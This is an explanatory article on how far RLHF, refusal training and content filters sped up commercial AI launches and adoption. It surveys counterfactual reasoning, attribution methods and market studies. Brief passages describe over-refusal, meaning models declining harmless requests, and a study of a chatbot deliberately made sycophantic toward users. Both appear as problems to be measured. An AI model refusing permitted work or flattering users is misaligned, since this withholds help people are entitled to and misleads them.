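# How much did safety techniques speed up the commercial deployment of AI?

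## What is being measured, and why does anyone want the number?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, AI programs that write text in response to text. Before releasing a model to customers, its developer usually trains it to give helpful answers and refuse certain requests, and adds filters to catch harmful material. Researchers developed these techniques at least partly to make AI safer. The techniques also helped turn laboratory models into products, and people who follow AI disagree about how much safety research sped up the industry.

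The acceleration from a safety technique is the time between the day a product launched and the day it would have launched had the technique not existed or arrived later. Nobody can observe the second date, so every estimate depends on an argument about what would otherwise have happened. Some of the disagreement also arises because people use "deployment" for several different events and "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) for training with different aims.

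### From base model to product

A developer first pre-trains a model on an enormous quantity of text, teaching it to predict what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of general-purpose AI, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but only continues whatever text it receives.

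Base models made poor products because they continue whatever text they are given, including requests. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the retrained InstructGPT models, compared them with GPT-3, the base model OpenAI was then selling. In one example, the request was to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable guess at how a web page of writing exercises would continue, but it is useless to a parent who wanted an explanation. Skilled users could get better results with carefully built prompts, and Fortune (2022) described the difficulty of getting the desired text as a problem with OpenAI's only commercial product. So a base model could find paying customers, but they had to work hard to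 get useful results.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest fix. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer continues training the model on those examples. The model still predicts the next word, but in the new text an answer follows each request. For the moon landing request, a writer might supply three plain sentences about astronauts and a rocket. After enough such examples, the model produces answers of the same kind to requests that were not in the examples.

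Good answers take time to write, and choosing between two finished answers is easier. RLHF exploits this. The model drafts two explanations of the moon landing, one about astronauts who flew a long way and walked on the moon, the other about the thrust of the descent engine, and a person picks the first as better for a six-year-old. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, a study of RLHF on simulated control tasks, give the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices. Written for two answers A and B, it is:

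P(person prefers A) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

Here r is the score of an answer and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. When β is 1, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then generates many answers with the main model, scores each with the reward model, and trains the main model to produce answers like those that scored well. InstructGPT's explanation of the moon landing began "People went to the moon". OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on written answers and then applied RLHF, so the contrast with GPT-3 does not isolate what RLHF added.

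A model that follows instructions will also follow harmful ones. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that this might make the models easier to misuse, and that they would have to learn to refuse certain instructions, which was still an open research problem. Refusal training tries to teach this. The developer collects harmful requests and trains the model, by imitation or by feedback, to decline them. The model should then politely decline to help plan a bank robbery, but answer the moon-landing request exactly as it did before. Refusing the moon-landing request because "landing" and "rocket" sound military would be over-refusal.

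Early refusal training taught models to either comply or refuse, based on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, calls this approach brittle and describes its replacement in GPT-5. The newer training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards any help that stays within the limits, so a model can give part of an answer. Refusal training may make less difference than it seems to, because models may refuse some requests without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI, the developer of the Grok models, as writing that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even with no safety-specific training data.

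A content filter is a separate program from the model, so a company can add, tighten or remove it without retraining anything or changing the model's capabilities. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier that can serve as one. The team defined categories of unwanted content (sexual, hateful, violent, harassing, or concerned with self-harm), wrote instructions for the people labelling examples, and used an automated search to find rare cases worth labelling. A filter like this finds nothing in the moon-landing request that fits a category, so it lets the request through. It can check the answer in the same way. If someone tricks the model into assisting with a crime that the filter covers, the filter can still block the text before the user sees it.

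### Two aims under one name

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF train a model towards whatever the people writing example replies and comparing the model's replies are told to favour. Neither method is specific to safety. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, paid workers asked the model for help with ordinary writing and questions and marked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful or abusive and marked the worse reply.

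The two aims conflicted strongly. A scoring model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, so a model that was good at scoring helpfulness tended to give the harmful reply a higher score. Scoring models trained on a mixture handled both. Likewise, finished assistants trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone were far easier to lead into harmful behaviour than those trained for both.

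Bai and colleagues also point out that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. OpenAI had presented it as the first application of its alignment research to a product, and reported fewer invented facts and slightly less toxic text, but the people choosing between answers were mostly teaching the model to do what customers asked. Some people include that training when they talk about "RLHF and safety", while others mean only refusals and filters. The first group will credit safety research with a good part of what made chatbots usable. The effect of refusals and filters alone on sales could be small or negative.

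*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes RLHF as "commercially valuable" because it includes helpfulness training and because it reduces behaviour, such as insulting users, that companies want to avoid whether or not they worry about catastrophe. This commercial value makes it more likely that RLHF had a real effect on products, but also more likely that companies would have achieved the same result on their own.

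### Deployment and the capability externality

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "deployment" to mean making a finished system available for its intended use, inside or outside the developer's company. The commercial question concerns outside use, which comes in stages. In a limited release, chosen users get access through a waitlist or vetting. In a general release, anyone in a supported country who signs up or pays can use the product. Business adoption follows when organisations build the product into their work, which may involve contracts, security reviews and staff training that the developer doesn't control.

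A technique can move one of these dates without changing the others. A better filter might let a company drop its waitlist in March instead of June, while a bank's legal department still takes nine months. The stages can be far apart even within one company. InstructGPT models were in beta for more than a year before OpenAI made them the default for its customers in January 2022. Anyone who claims that safety work "accelerated deployment" therefore needs to specify which stage.

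The usual name for the side effect, "capabilities externality", comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to reduce the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophe from AI ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In economics, an externality is an effect that falls on people outside a transaction. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a chart that plots models by general capability on one axis and a safety score on the other. A researcher can improve on a starting model by raising the safety score alone or by raising both. In the second case, the extra capability is the externality.

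Their examples include the techniques at issue. They argue that training on user preferences over general tasks such as summarising or coding can make a model generally more capable, since "users prefer smarter models". Similarly, one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate. They advise researchers to measure how a new method affects both safety and capability, and to report the two results together. In their example, a system gets better at spotting unusual images as it gets more accurate at recognising images, so a safety researcher should show a gain beyond what better accuracy alone would bring.

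The term needs a broader meaning when the question is about deployment. Safety work may make a model more capable, make it more useful at the same level of capability, or only bring it into use sooner. A content filter scores close to zero on the chart that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe, yet it could bring a launch forward by months if the company was holding back for fear of scandal. They do mention the objection that safety work might create a false sense of security and lead to earlier deployment. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort, and that the field should be on its guard later. That was a fair answer in 2022, before ChatGPT, but it is now dated.

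### Who wants the number

An estimate of the acceleration is most directly useful to researchers deciding what to work on. Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied a questionnaire for authors to attach to their papers, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman filled one in for their own work on RLHF. They wrote that better reward models had already brought large gains in language models, and that these gains "plausibly contribute to hastening transformative AI and x-risk". They expected such research to do more good than harm on balance but said they were unsure, and they had no estimate of the acceleration to help them judge.

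An undated forum post, *Project Proposal*, says safety researchers commonly reasoned that there was little point in holding back, because somebody else would probably do the same work within about six months. Its author mostly agreed, but knew of no thorough evaluation of this argument and suspected that people who wanted to continue their research found it convenient. The post suggests that, if early work looks promising, one to four people spend up to two years on the question and produce practical guidelines.

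People who see AI development as a dangerous race may find even a small speedup too large. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that even if RLHF was coming anyway, getting it slightly earlier matters a great deal, because early progress is exponential and small early gains have large consequences later. But a one-time gain in steady exponential growth brings every later milestone forward by the same amount. If, for illustration, progress doubles every year and a technique raises its level once by 5 percent, each later milestone arrives about 26 days sooner, whether it was two years away or ten. The head start grows only if the technique also raises the growth rate, for example by attracting investors. The post is still right that the days add up if every safety researcher excuses a few.

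Funders face a related choice between technical research and political work. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that, without regulation, cautious companies adopt safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones skip them and take the lead. This argument depends on safety methods slowing the companies that use them. If RLHF got companies to market sooner, the argument fails for RLHF, although it might hold for slow testing or strict refusals. A funder who fears both faster deployment and reckless companies taking the lead needs to know which techniques speed companies up and which slow them down.

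Whether an acceleration is large also depends on the comparison. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal model of how fast to develop AI, bases its example on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the final stretch of development before AI outperforms top experts lasts 18 months at full speed, and the leading country can delay for about a year before its rival catches up. Compared with that year, a few days would hardly matter, but three months would matter a lot. The paper states that its figures "are not estimates", and it does not estimate how far past safety techniques moved a launch date.

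Claims about speed are much easier to find than measurements. Liu (2023), in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, writes that RLHF can build users' trust and "accelerate technology adoption". Liu names the right comparison, a world without RLHF, but gives no adoption figures with or without it. Bai and colleagues likewise call aligned models more "deployable" than raw ones, but they tested how well the models perform, not how soon anyone could launch them.

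Searches found no formal causal estimate of how much any of these techniques moved a launch date or an adoption rate, though one may exist. The nearest thing to a measurement is in *Safetywashing* (2024), which examines how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability and recommends that every new test report that correlation. The correlation can expose capability gains presented as safety progress, but it includes no information about when products were deployed. A model in *notes on risk compensation* describes a company that responds to better safety by taking more risk, enough in some cases to cancel or outweigh the benefit, but it does not show how strongly real companies respond. That leaves informal guesses, including one by Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF as groundwork for supervising more capable systems.

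## Compared with what? How can the effect be calculated?

Christiano's guess, like everyone else's, is about how much later things would have happened without RLHF. That depends heavily on what "without RLHF" means, and people mean at least three different things by it.

The most extreme comparison is with a world in which the technique never exists and nothing takes its place. If a company refuses to open its chatbot to the public without a content filter, then in this world the chatbot never launches, and the acceleration from the filter is infinite. Anyone who credits a technique with all the revenue of the product that uses it is making this assumption, though few people would defend it if they had to state it.

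More plausibly, someone else develops the technique later, and the replacement time is how much later. Safety researchers who told themselves that others would do the same work within about six months were estimating this time.

Alternatively, the developer doesn't wait and uses the next best substitute, such as a list of banned words instead of an AI classifier, or supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF. The product may then launch on the same day but be worse. In that case, the safety technique didn't bring the launch forward, but it may still have sped up adoption, because a better product wins customers faster.

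The right counterfactual depends on the decision. A researcher deciding whether to publish a method should ask when somebody else would publish it and what companies would use in the meantime. A government that bans a method stops every supplier at once, so only the substitutes matter. For past launches, the company would presumably have chosen the cheaper of waiting and substituting, so an estimate that assumes it waited for the full replacement time is likely to be too high.

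### The launch date

A company can launch a product once it has trained the model, made it usable, put adequate safeguards in place, found enough computing capacity to serve customers, and obtained whatever approval buyers or regulators demand. The simplest model of the launch date is that the company launches as soon as the last of these is ready:

launch = the latest of (trained, usable, safeguarded, supplied with capacity, approved)

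Here is an invented example, in months from the day the base model finishes training.

| | Trained | Usable | Safeguarded | Capacity | Approved | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard technique | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | **5** |
| Without it | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | **9** |
| With it, capacity late | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 | **8** |
| Without it, capacity late | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 2 | **9** |

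In the top row, safeguards are the last thing to be ready, so the company launches in month 5. Without the technique, they would be ready in month 9, so the acceleration is 4 months. Suppose instead that the company's chips arrive only in month 8. The company then launches in month 8 with the technique and month 9 without it, so the acceleration is 1 month. The technique's replacement time is 4 months in both cases, but in the second the company would have spent 3 of those months waiting for chips anyway.

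A technique therefore normally speeds up deployment by no more than its replacement time, although the effect can be larger if a delay would have made the company miss a fixed date, such as one in a contract for chips. A technique with a long replacement time can even have no effect. Suppose researchers publish a filtering method in 2018 that someone else would have published in 2020, and no company has a model worth filtering until 2022. The replacement time is two years, but the acceleration is zero unless the two extra years of practice made the 2022 filters better.

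When the dates are uncertain, estimators should calculate the acceleration for each possible set of dates and then average the results, instead of using one best guess for each date. If capacity is equally likely to arrive in month 4 or month 8, the acceleration is 4 months in the first case and 1 month in the second, so the expected acceleration is 2.5 months. Averaging the capacity dates first gives month 6 and an acceleration of 3 months, which is too high.

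The same example also explains many apparent disagreements about whether safety work slows deployment. If the company hadn't cared about safeguards, it would have launched in month 4, when its capacity arrived. The decision to require safeguards therefore delayed the launch by one month, and given that decision, the technique brought it forward by four. Someone who says that safety delayed the product and someone who says that safety research sped it up can both be right.

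The model's weakest assumption is that the company can't control when its product counts as safeguarded, just as it can't control when chips arrive. A company sets its own safety standard and may lower it as waiting gets more expensive. In the example, the company might have accepted a cruder safeguard in month 6, which would cut the acceleration to 1 month, or opened a waitlist in month 4 and left general release for later.

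### Two techniques, one delay

Suppose the company in the example requires both refusal training and a content filter, and that its safeguards would not be ready until month 9 if it lacked one or both. A researcher studying refusal training calculates an acceleration of 4 months, and another studying filters gets the same result. Both are correct, but adding their results gives 8 months, which overstates the combined effect. With neither technique, the company would still have launched in month 9, only 4 months later than it did.

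A standard way to divide the 4 months is the Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of cooperative games. In the form given by *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), the share of technique i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of techniques, S runs over every group of techniques that leaves out i, |S| is the number of techniques in the group, and v(S) is the number of months the company gains if it has only that group. The formula averages how much a technique adds when its turn comes, over every possible order of adding the techniques. With two techniques there are two orders. If refusal training comes first, it adds nothing because the company still lacks a filter, and the filter then adds 4 months. If the filter comes first, it adds nothing and refusal training then adds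 4 months. Each technique averages 2 months, and the shares add up to the total of 4. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists adding up to the total among the properties that uniquely define the Shapley value, along with equal shares for equal contributors and no share for a technique that never helps.

These shares can mislead someone who uses them to make a decision. In a changed example where either technique would satisfy the company on its own, whichever comes first adds 4 months and the other adds nothing, so each again gets a share of 2. Yet removing one technique loses 4 months in the original example and none in the changed one. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) calls causes synergistic if the effect needs all of them and redundant if any one would do, and points out that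 Shapley values fail to separate the two. A researcher deciding whether to release a filter needs to know which case applies.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example of the same weakness. Its formula is X1 + 2·X2·X3, where each X averages zero but equals 1 in this case, so the result is 3. The Shapley split gives each X a credit of 1. But setting X1 to zero lowers the result by 1, while setting either X2 or X3 to zero lowers it by 2. The paper instead gives X2 and X3 a single joint credit. For AI products, the equivalent would be one figure for "refusal training and filters together" wherever a company needs both.

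Shapley shares also depend on which techniques are counted. If the company needs a third technique as much as the other two, counting it lowers each share from 2 months to 1⅓, even though the launch date is the same. The shares are therefore a poor measure of how much sooner the launch happened. Most of the estimates worth having instead compare the actual launch date with the likely date without a given technique or group of techniques.

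### Why effects can add up to more than everything

The effects of different causes can add up to more than the total, although their shares of variance do add up to 100 percent, at least when the causes are independent. So people who distrust large estimates because the claimed effects can't together exceed the total are half right. In the 2023 dispute over ChatGPT, for instance, one objection was that such claims would together far exceed all the variation in AI investment.

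Suppose 25 independent things influence a launch date, and each is equally likely to bring it forward by 10 days or push it back by 10 days. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so each cause contributes 10² = 100. The variances of independent causes add, so the total is 2,500, and the launch date's typical deviation is the square root of that, 50 days. Each cause explains 100/2,500, or 4 percent, of the variance, and the 25 shares add up to 100 percent. But the effects, ignoring direction, add up to 250 days, five times the typical deviation, because they usually go in different directions and largely cancel.

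The variance in launch times still limits how large an effect can plausibly be. A cause that explains 4 percent of the variance has an effect of √0.04, or one fifth, of the standard deviation. If comparable launches vary by about 50 days in total, no independent factor can routinely move them by 100. A rare event could, because it affects few launches, and the invention of a new training method is arguably a rare event. This check is therefore better for detecting inflated claims about ordinary business decisions than about RLHF.

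### Before and after a launch

Measuring the effect requires cases that differ in the safety technique used and in little else. Since 2025, economists who study demand for language models have published useful data and methods, though nearly always to answer other questions.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used event studies, which follow an outcome in the days before and after an event. They measured how many tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, each model processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. They write that the ideal experiment would give randomly chosen users access to a new model and withhold it from others. Without that experiment, they had to assume that nothing else disturbed the market at the time of the launch, and that the launch didn't automatically switch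 users over from a model that was being retired.

Most launches did not visibly raise total use above its existing trend. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from xAI. Almost all users of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add new use. Fradkin's earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that adoption of a new model levels off within weeks, so a short window should capture most of the effect on that marketplace.

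If the arrival of an entire new model barely shows in the total, the effect of a single safety technique will be very hard to see. It is better to study a change in safeguards on a model that otherwise stays the same, such as when a company loosens a filter. That requires daily usage figures, the exact date of the change, and a record of whatever else the company changed that week. Dates can be hard to pin down because models are sometimes available before their official launch. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was available about ten days before the full launch, and OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter under the name "Optimus Alpha" before announcing it.

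Investors react faster than users, but their reactions are harder to interpret. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of an economics workshop, describes work by Maryam Farboodi and Isaiah Andrews showing that yields on long-term bonds fell after major model releases. Investors may have come to expect less growth or to fear a catastrophe less, but we can't tell which from the yields alone.

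An event study can't separate the effect of a change from a general trend. Difference-in-differences partly corrects for this by subtracting the change in a comparison group. Say a company loosens the filter on one model and its use rises from 100 to 130, while use of a similar model with an unchanged filter rises from 100 to 120. The estimated effect is 30 − 20 = 10. The method assumes that use of the two models would have grown equally without the change, and that the change didn't affect use of the comparison model. The second assumption fails easily in this market. If total use is flat and 10 users move from the comparison model to the loosened one, the figures become 110 and 90, and the estimated effect is 20, even though the loosened model gained only 10 and the industry gained nothing. The findings of Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be a very poor comparison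 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o would be a fairly good one.

Applying difference-in-differences to launch dates is even harder. It requires companies that got a technique late for reasons unrelated to how ready they were to launch. Once researchers publish a method, every company can read about it on the same day, so there is no untreated group. An event study around a launch measures the launch's effects, so it can't show when the launch would otherwise have happened. Estimating that date requires records of when each requirement was met. Companies have these records, but outsiders must piece them together from waitlists, release notes and announcements.

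### The same model with and without

A cleaner comparison holds the model fixed and varies only its behaviour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Some participants used an ordinary chatbot and others used a version made more sycophantic. Participants did not know which model or instructions they had. Afterwards, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future task, and some of them were given their choice, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. Those with the more sycophantic version were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a small effect with only weak statistical support. They also rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

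The same design would work for refusals and filters. It needs two versions of one model, random assignment, and heavy use by each participant, because over-refusal happens only occasionally. If a model wrongly refuses one harmless request in 200, a participant who makes ten requests has about a 5 percent chance of seeing this. Companies can run such tests on millions of customers. Outsiders mostly have to wait for a company to release two matching versions of a model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are one candidate pair.

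Even a perfect pair measures only how much people like each version once both are available, not whether a safety technique made the launch possible. If a filter's main commercial value is that the company's lawyers allow the launch, customers may well prefer the version without it, and the experiment will show the filter only as a drawback.

### What buyers would pay

Choice experiments ask people to choose between hypothetical products. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user made six choices, each time picking one of two hypothetical plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether staff might read conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. In the statistical model, each feature adds to or subtracts from a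 plan's score; RLHF uses essentially the same model to turn comparisons into scores. A feature's dollar value is the amount it adds to the score divided by the amount one extra dollar of price subtracts. Users most valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations, at $11.20 a month.

Nobody in that survey chose between stricter and looser refusals, but a researcher could add a line such as "declines about 1 in 100 harmless requests" and calculate its dollar value in the same way. To learn anything about adoption, the researcher would also have to include the answers of people who pick neither plan. Zou left those answers out of the estimate, so the dollar values describe choices between plans, not decisions about whether to use AI. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a design that treats "None" as a main outcome. They planned for about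 5,000 respondents and 50,000 choices, which suggests the scale required.

People may not do what they say they would, and a value found for one use may not apply to another. Ash, Capozza and Galletta found in *Demand for Conversational AI* that making a service free raised interest sharply, but less for friendship and romance, where people seem to care how using it looks. A price for refusals estimated on office work might be badly wrong for companion chatbots.

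The other extreme is to use the value of the whole product. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimated how much money American adults would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. The mean was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026, while the median was only $3.40 and then $11.40, so a minority who value chatbots very highly account for most of the total. Crediting RLHF with the full $124.50 assumes that chatbots would be worth nothing without it, which is the never-exists counterfactual again.

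Demand models try to split up a total like that. The closest template for valuing the training that follows the base model is *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025). It uses data from LMArena, where users type a request, see replies from two randomly chosen, anonymous models, and vote for the better one. Caoui estimated how votes depend on the features of the reply and the model, then calculated how much better off users were with the models of July 2025 than with those of July 2024. The gain was 38 percent if people pick the best model for every request and 54 percent if they stay with one company. For the average user, greater model intelligence accounted for 61 percent of the gain. Tone, readability and formatting accounted for the other 39 percent, and for 44 to 47 percent when people wanted practical guidance.

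The remaining 39 percent does not measure the contribution of RLHF, for three reasons. Supervised fine-tuning also shapes tone and formatting. Caoui measures intelligence partly by test scores and reasoning ability, which further training of the base model also improves. And the models from both years had gone through such training, so the comparison is between better and worse versions of it. To measure the effect of RLHF this way, researchers would have to enter the same model in the arena twice, once with RLHF and once with the best substitute.

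Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, added refusals to a model of the same kind, also with LMArena data, and simulated how market shares change when companies adopt different rules about what to refuse. In their results, strict rules at the leading companies let weaker open models (those anyone can download and run) compete for risky requests. Some of the users a company loses through its refusals therefore go to rivals, so adding up the losses of individual companies would overstate the industry's loss.

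Differences in quality complicate all demand models, because better AI models attract more users and also differ in price, safety training and much else. When Demirer and colleagues ignored differences in quality, a 1 percent higher price went with 0.55 percent less use. When they compared different hosts of the same open model, the figure doubled to about 1.1 percent. A study of safeguards that ignored quality could similarly credit them with customers who came for the model's capability. Comparing hosts might help there too, if enough of them ran the same open model with different filters.

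*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, shows how much such estimates can depend on assumptions. Prices of individual models hardly changed over 27 weeks, so Lisk had to group the models into 20 broader products to get usable variation. The size of the whole market was unknown, so Lisk assumed it was twice the observed use and estimated that a 1 percent price rise cut use by 0.78 percent. Assuming a market 1.5 times the observed use raised that figure to 1.10 percent, and assuming one three times the observed use gave the implausible result that higher prices attract customers. Lisk's finding that customers switch mostly among open models or among proprietary ones, and much less between the two groups, was more robust.

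Effects measured in dollars or market share still have to be converted into time. In a market that grows by a fraction g each week, a one-time increase in use by a fraction x saves ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g) weeks, so the same increase saves less time when the market grows faster. Use in Lisk's data roughly tripled, from 3.23 to 9.89 trillion tokens a week, growing about 4.4 percent per week. At that rate, for example, a technique that raised use by 10 percent would bring adoption forward by about two weeks, and one that raised it by 50 percent would bring it forward by a little over nine.

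### Excuses, bundles and famous cases

For many launches, the only evidence about the binding constraint is the company's own account, and companies have reasons to give a slanted one. A company short of chips may prefer to say it is taking extra care over safety, and one that rushed may say its safeguards made the launch possible. The launch-date model offers a partial check. If safeguards were the last requirement, the launch should follow soon after they are finished. If it comes two months later, the company was probably waiting for something else. Statements made before the launch deserve more weight because the company couldn't yet fit them to the outcome.

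Simultaneous changes are a more serious problem. A big launch may bring a new model, new training, a new interface, a new price and publicity on the same day. If these always arrive together, no statistical method can separate their effects, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. The useful cases are those where a company changed only one thing and the change got no publicity.

Researchers tend to start with famous launches because those come to mind first. For their OpenRouter case studies, Demirer and colleagues picked models that were successful on arrival. That is reasonable for studying where users come from, but it would inflate an estimate of how a typical launch performs. Suppose safeguards were the binding constraint in 2 of 20 launches and sped up each of the two by 4 months, and that those two made the news. Someone who studied only the famous pair would report an average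 speedup of 4 months, when the average over all 20 is 0.4 months, or about 12 days. Researchers can avoid this bias by listing every launch in a period before looking at how any of them turned out.

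## How much of the models' usefulness came from RLHF?

Without RLHF, companies could still have used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written answers. RLHF's contribution is therefore how much more useful a model is with both kinds of training than with supervised fine-tuning alone. Few experiments have measured that difference, and most of them date from 2022 and 2023, so they are evidence about the first chatbots and only indirectly about current models.

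### The InstructGPT experiment

The fullest measurement comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), by the team that built InstructGPT. The team trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote about 13,000 good answers for supervised fine-tuning. Then, to train a reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking saves labour because putting nine answers in order settles 36 comparisons. Finally, the team trained the main model to score well with the reward model, using about 31,000 requests and no further human judgments.

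A model that chases a score may drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. To limit this, the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. For an answer y to a request x, the training tried to maximise:

r(x, y) − k · ln[ P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, P is the probability the model now gives the answer, P₀ is the probability the supervised model gave it, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for an answer that is as likely as before, and 2.3k for one that has become ten times as likely. The final version's training also included ordinary text prediction, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation.

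The judges were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who had passed a screening test. They compared how the models answered requests from OpenAI customers whose data the team had kept out of training. All the models in the table have 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

| Model compared with InstructGPT | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
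|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' written answers | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79 ± 4% |

The third row isolates the effect of RLHF. Contractors preferred the model with RLHF to the one without it nearly three times in four, which is a lead of about one point in the formula that links scores to choices. That is more than half of InstructGPT's lead of about 1.7 points over plain GPT-3, but the measurements are too rough to conclude that RLHF produced more than half of the improvement. For example, InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 with worked examples was about 0.9 points, which would make a good prompt worth as much as supervised fine-tuning. Yet the supervised model did clearly better than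 prompted GPT-3 when contractors compared the two directly.

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The InstructGPT model had been trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the result reflects their combined effect, though people sometimes credit it to RLHF alone.

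Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the model had not simply learned its trainers' tastes. The results also changed little on requests that customers had written for GPT-3. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, and such noise pulls preference rates towards 50 percent, so it probably hides some of the difference between models.

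A bigger problem for the counterfactual is that the RLHF model benefited from more human work. It learned from the written answers and then from the rankings, while the supervised model had only the written answers. A company that didn't know about RLHF would presumably have spent the ranking budget on something else, such as better written answers, which might have narrowed the gap. Computing power was a minor consideration. By the team's figures, the RLHF model needed about 1.6 percent as much as GPT-3's original training, and the supervised model about 0.1 percent.

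### OpenAI sold supervised models first

OpenAI had customers for instruction-following models before it sold one trained with RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their training prompts from people trying out earlier InstructGPT models, which had learned only from written answers.

The InstructGPT models that OpenAI later sold also differed from the ones in the experiment. OpenAI noted in its January 2022 announcement that it had trained them with a "similar but slightly different" method. It later explained that one of them, text-davinci-002, had been trained to imitate answers written by people and model answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. This is supervised fine-tuning, although it used human ratings to select the model answers. Outsiders who studied text-davinci-002 closely took it for an RLHF model for months, so the difference can't have been obvious. But the highly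 rated answers came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 would have gained part of the benefit by imitating them.

Its successor, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF, and OpenAI released it on 28 November 2022, days before ChatGPT. Comparing the two models therefore roughly compares supervised fine-tuning with RLHF in paid products. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports one set of tests. Scale is a data-labelling company that supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had a reason to favour that model.

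In its most informative test, both models sorted 250 restaurant and shop reviews into positive, negative and neutral. When the prompt included four worked examples, the supervised model got 91.6 percent right and the RLHF model 87.2 percent, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than the supervised model's, and about as good as the supervised model's with examples. On this task, RLHF saved users from having to show the model what to do, but didn't make it better at judging reviews. Not having to give examples matters more to the public than to a programmer who writes one careful prompt and uses it many times.

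Scale found larger differences in writing. The RLHF model could write a rhyming poem and made a fair attempt at Shakespeare's metre, while the supervised model mostly failed to rhyme and did not attempt the metre. The RLHF model was also wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for the supervised model. Scale judged the extra text usually helpful, but recommended the older supervised model to customers who wanted brevity.

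Other things may have changed between the two models. OpenAI said that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so even models trained by the same method could have learned from different data. It did not publish enough to rule out other improvements. Some developers who used the models regularly felt that the big improvement came between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and that the improvement from there to text-davinci-003 was much less clear. This comparison has the same weakness, because text-davinci-002 had a newer and stronger base model than GPT-3 as well as supervised fine-tuning.

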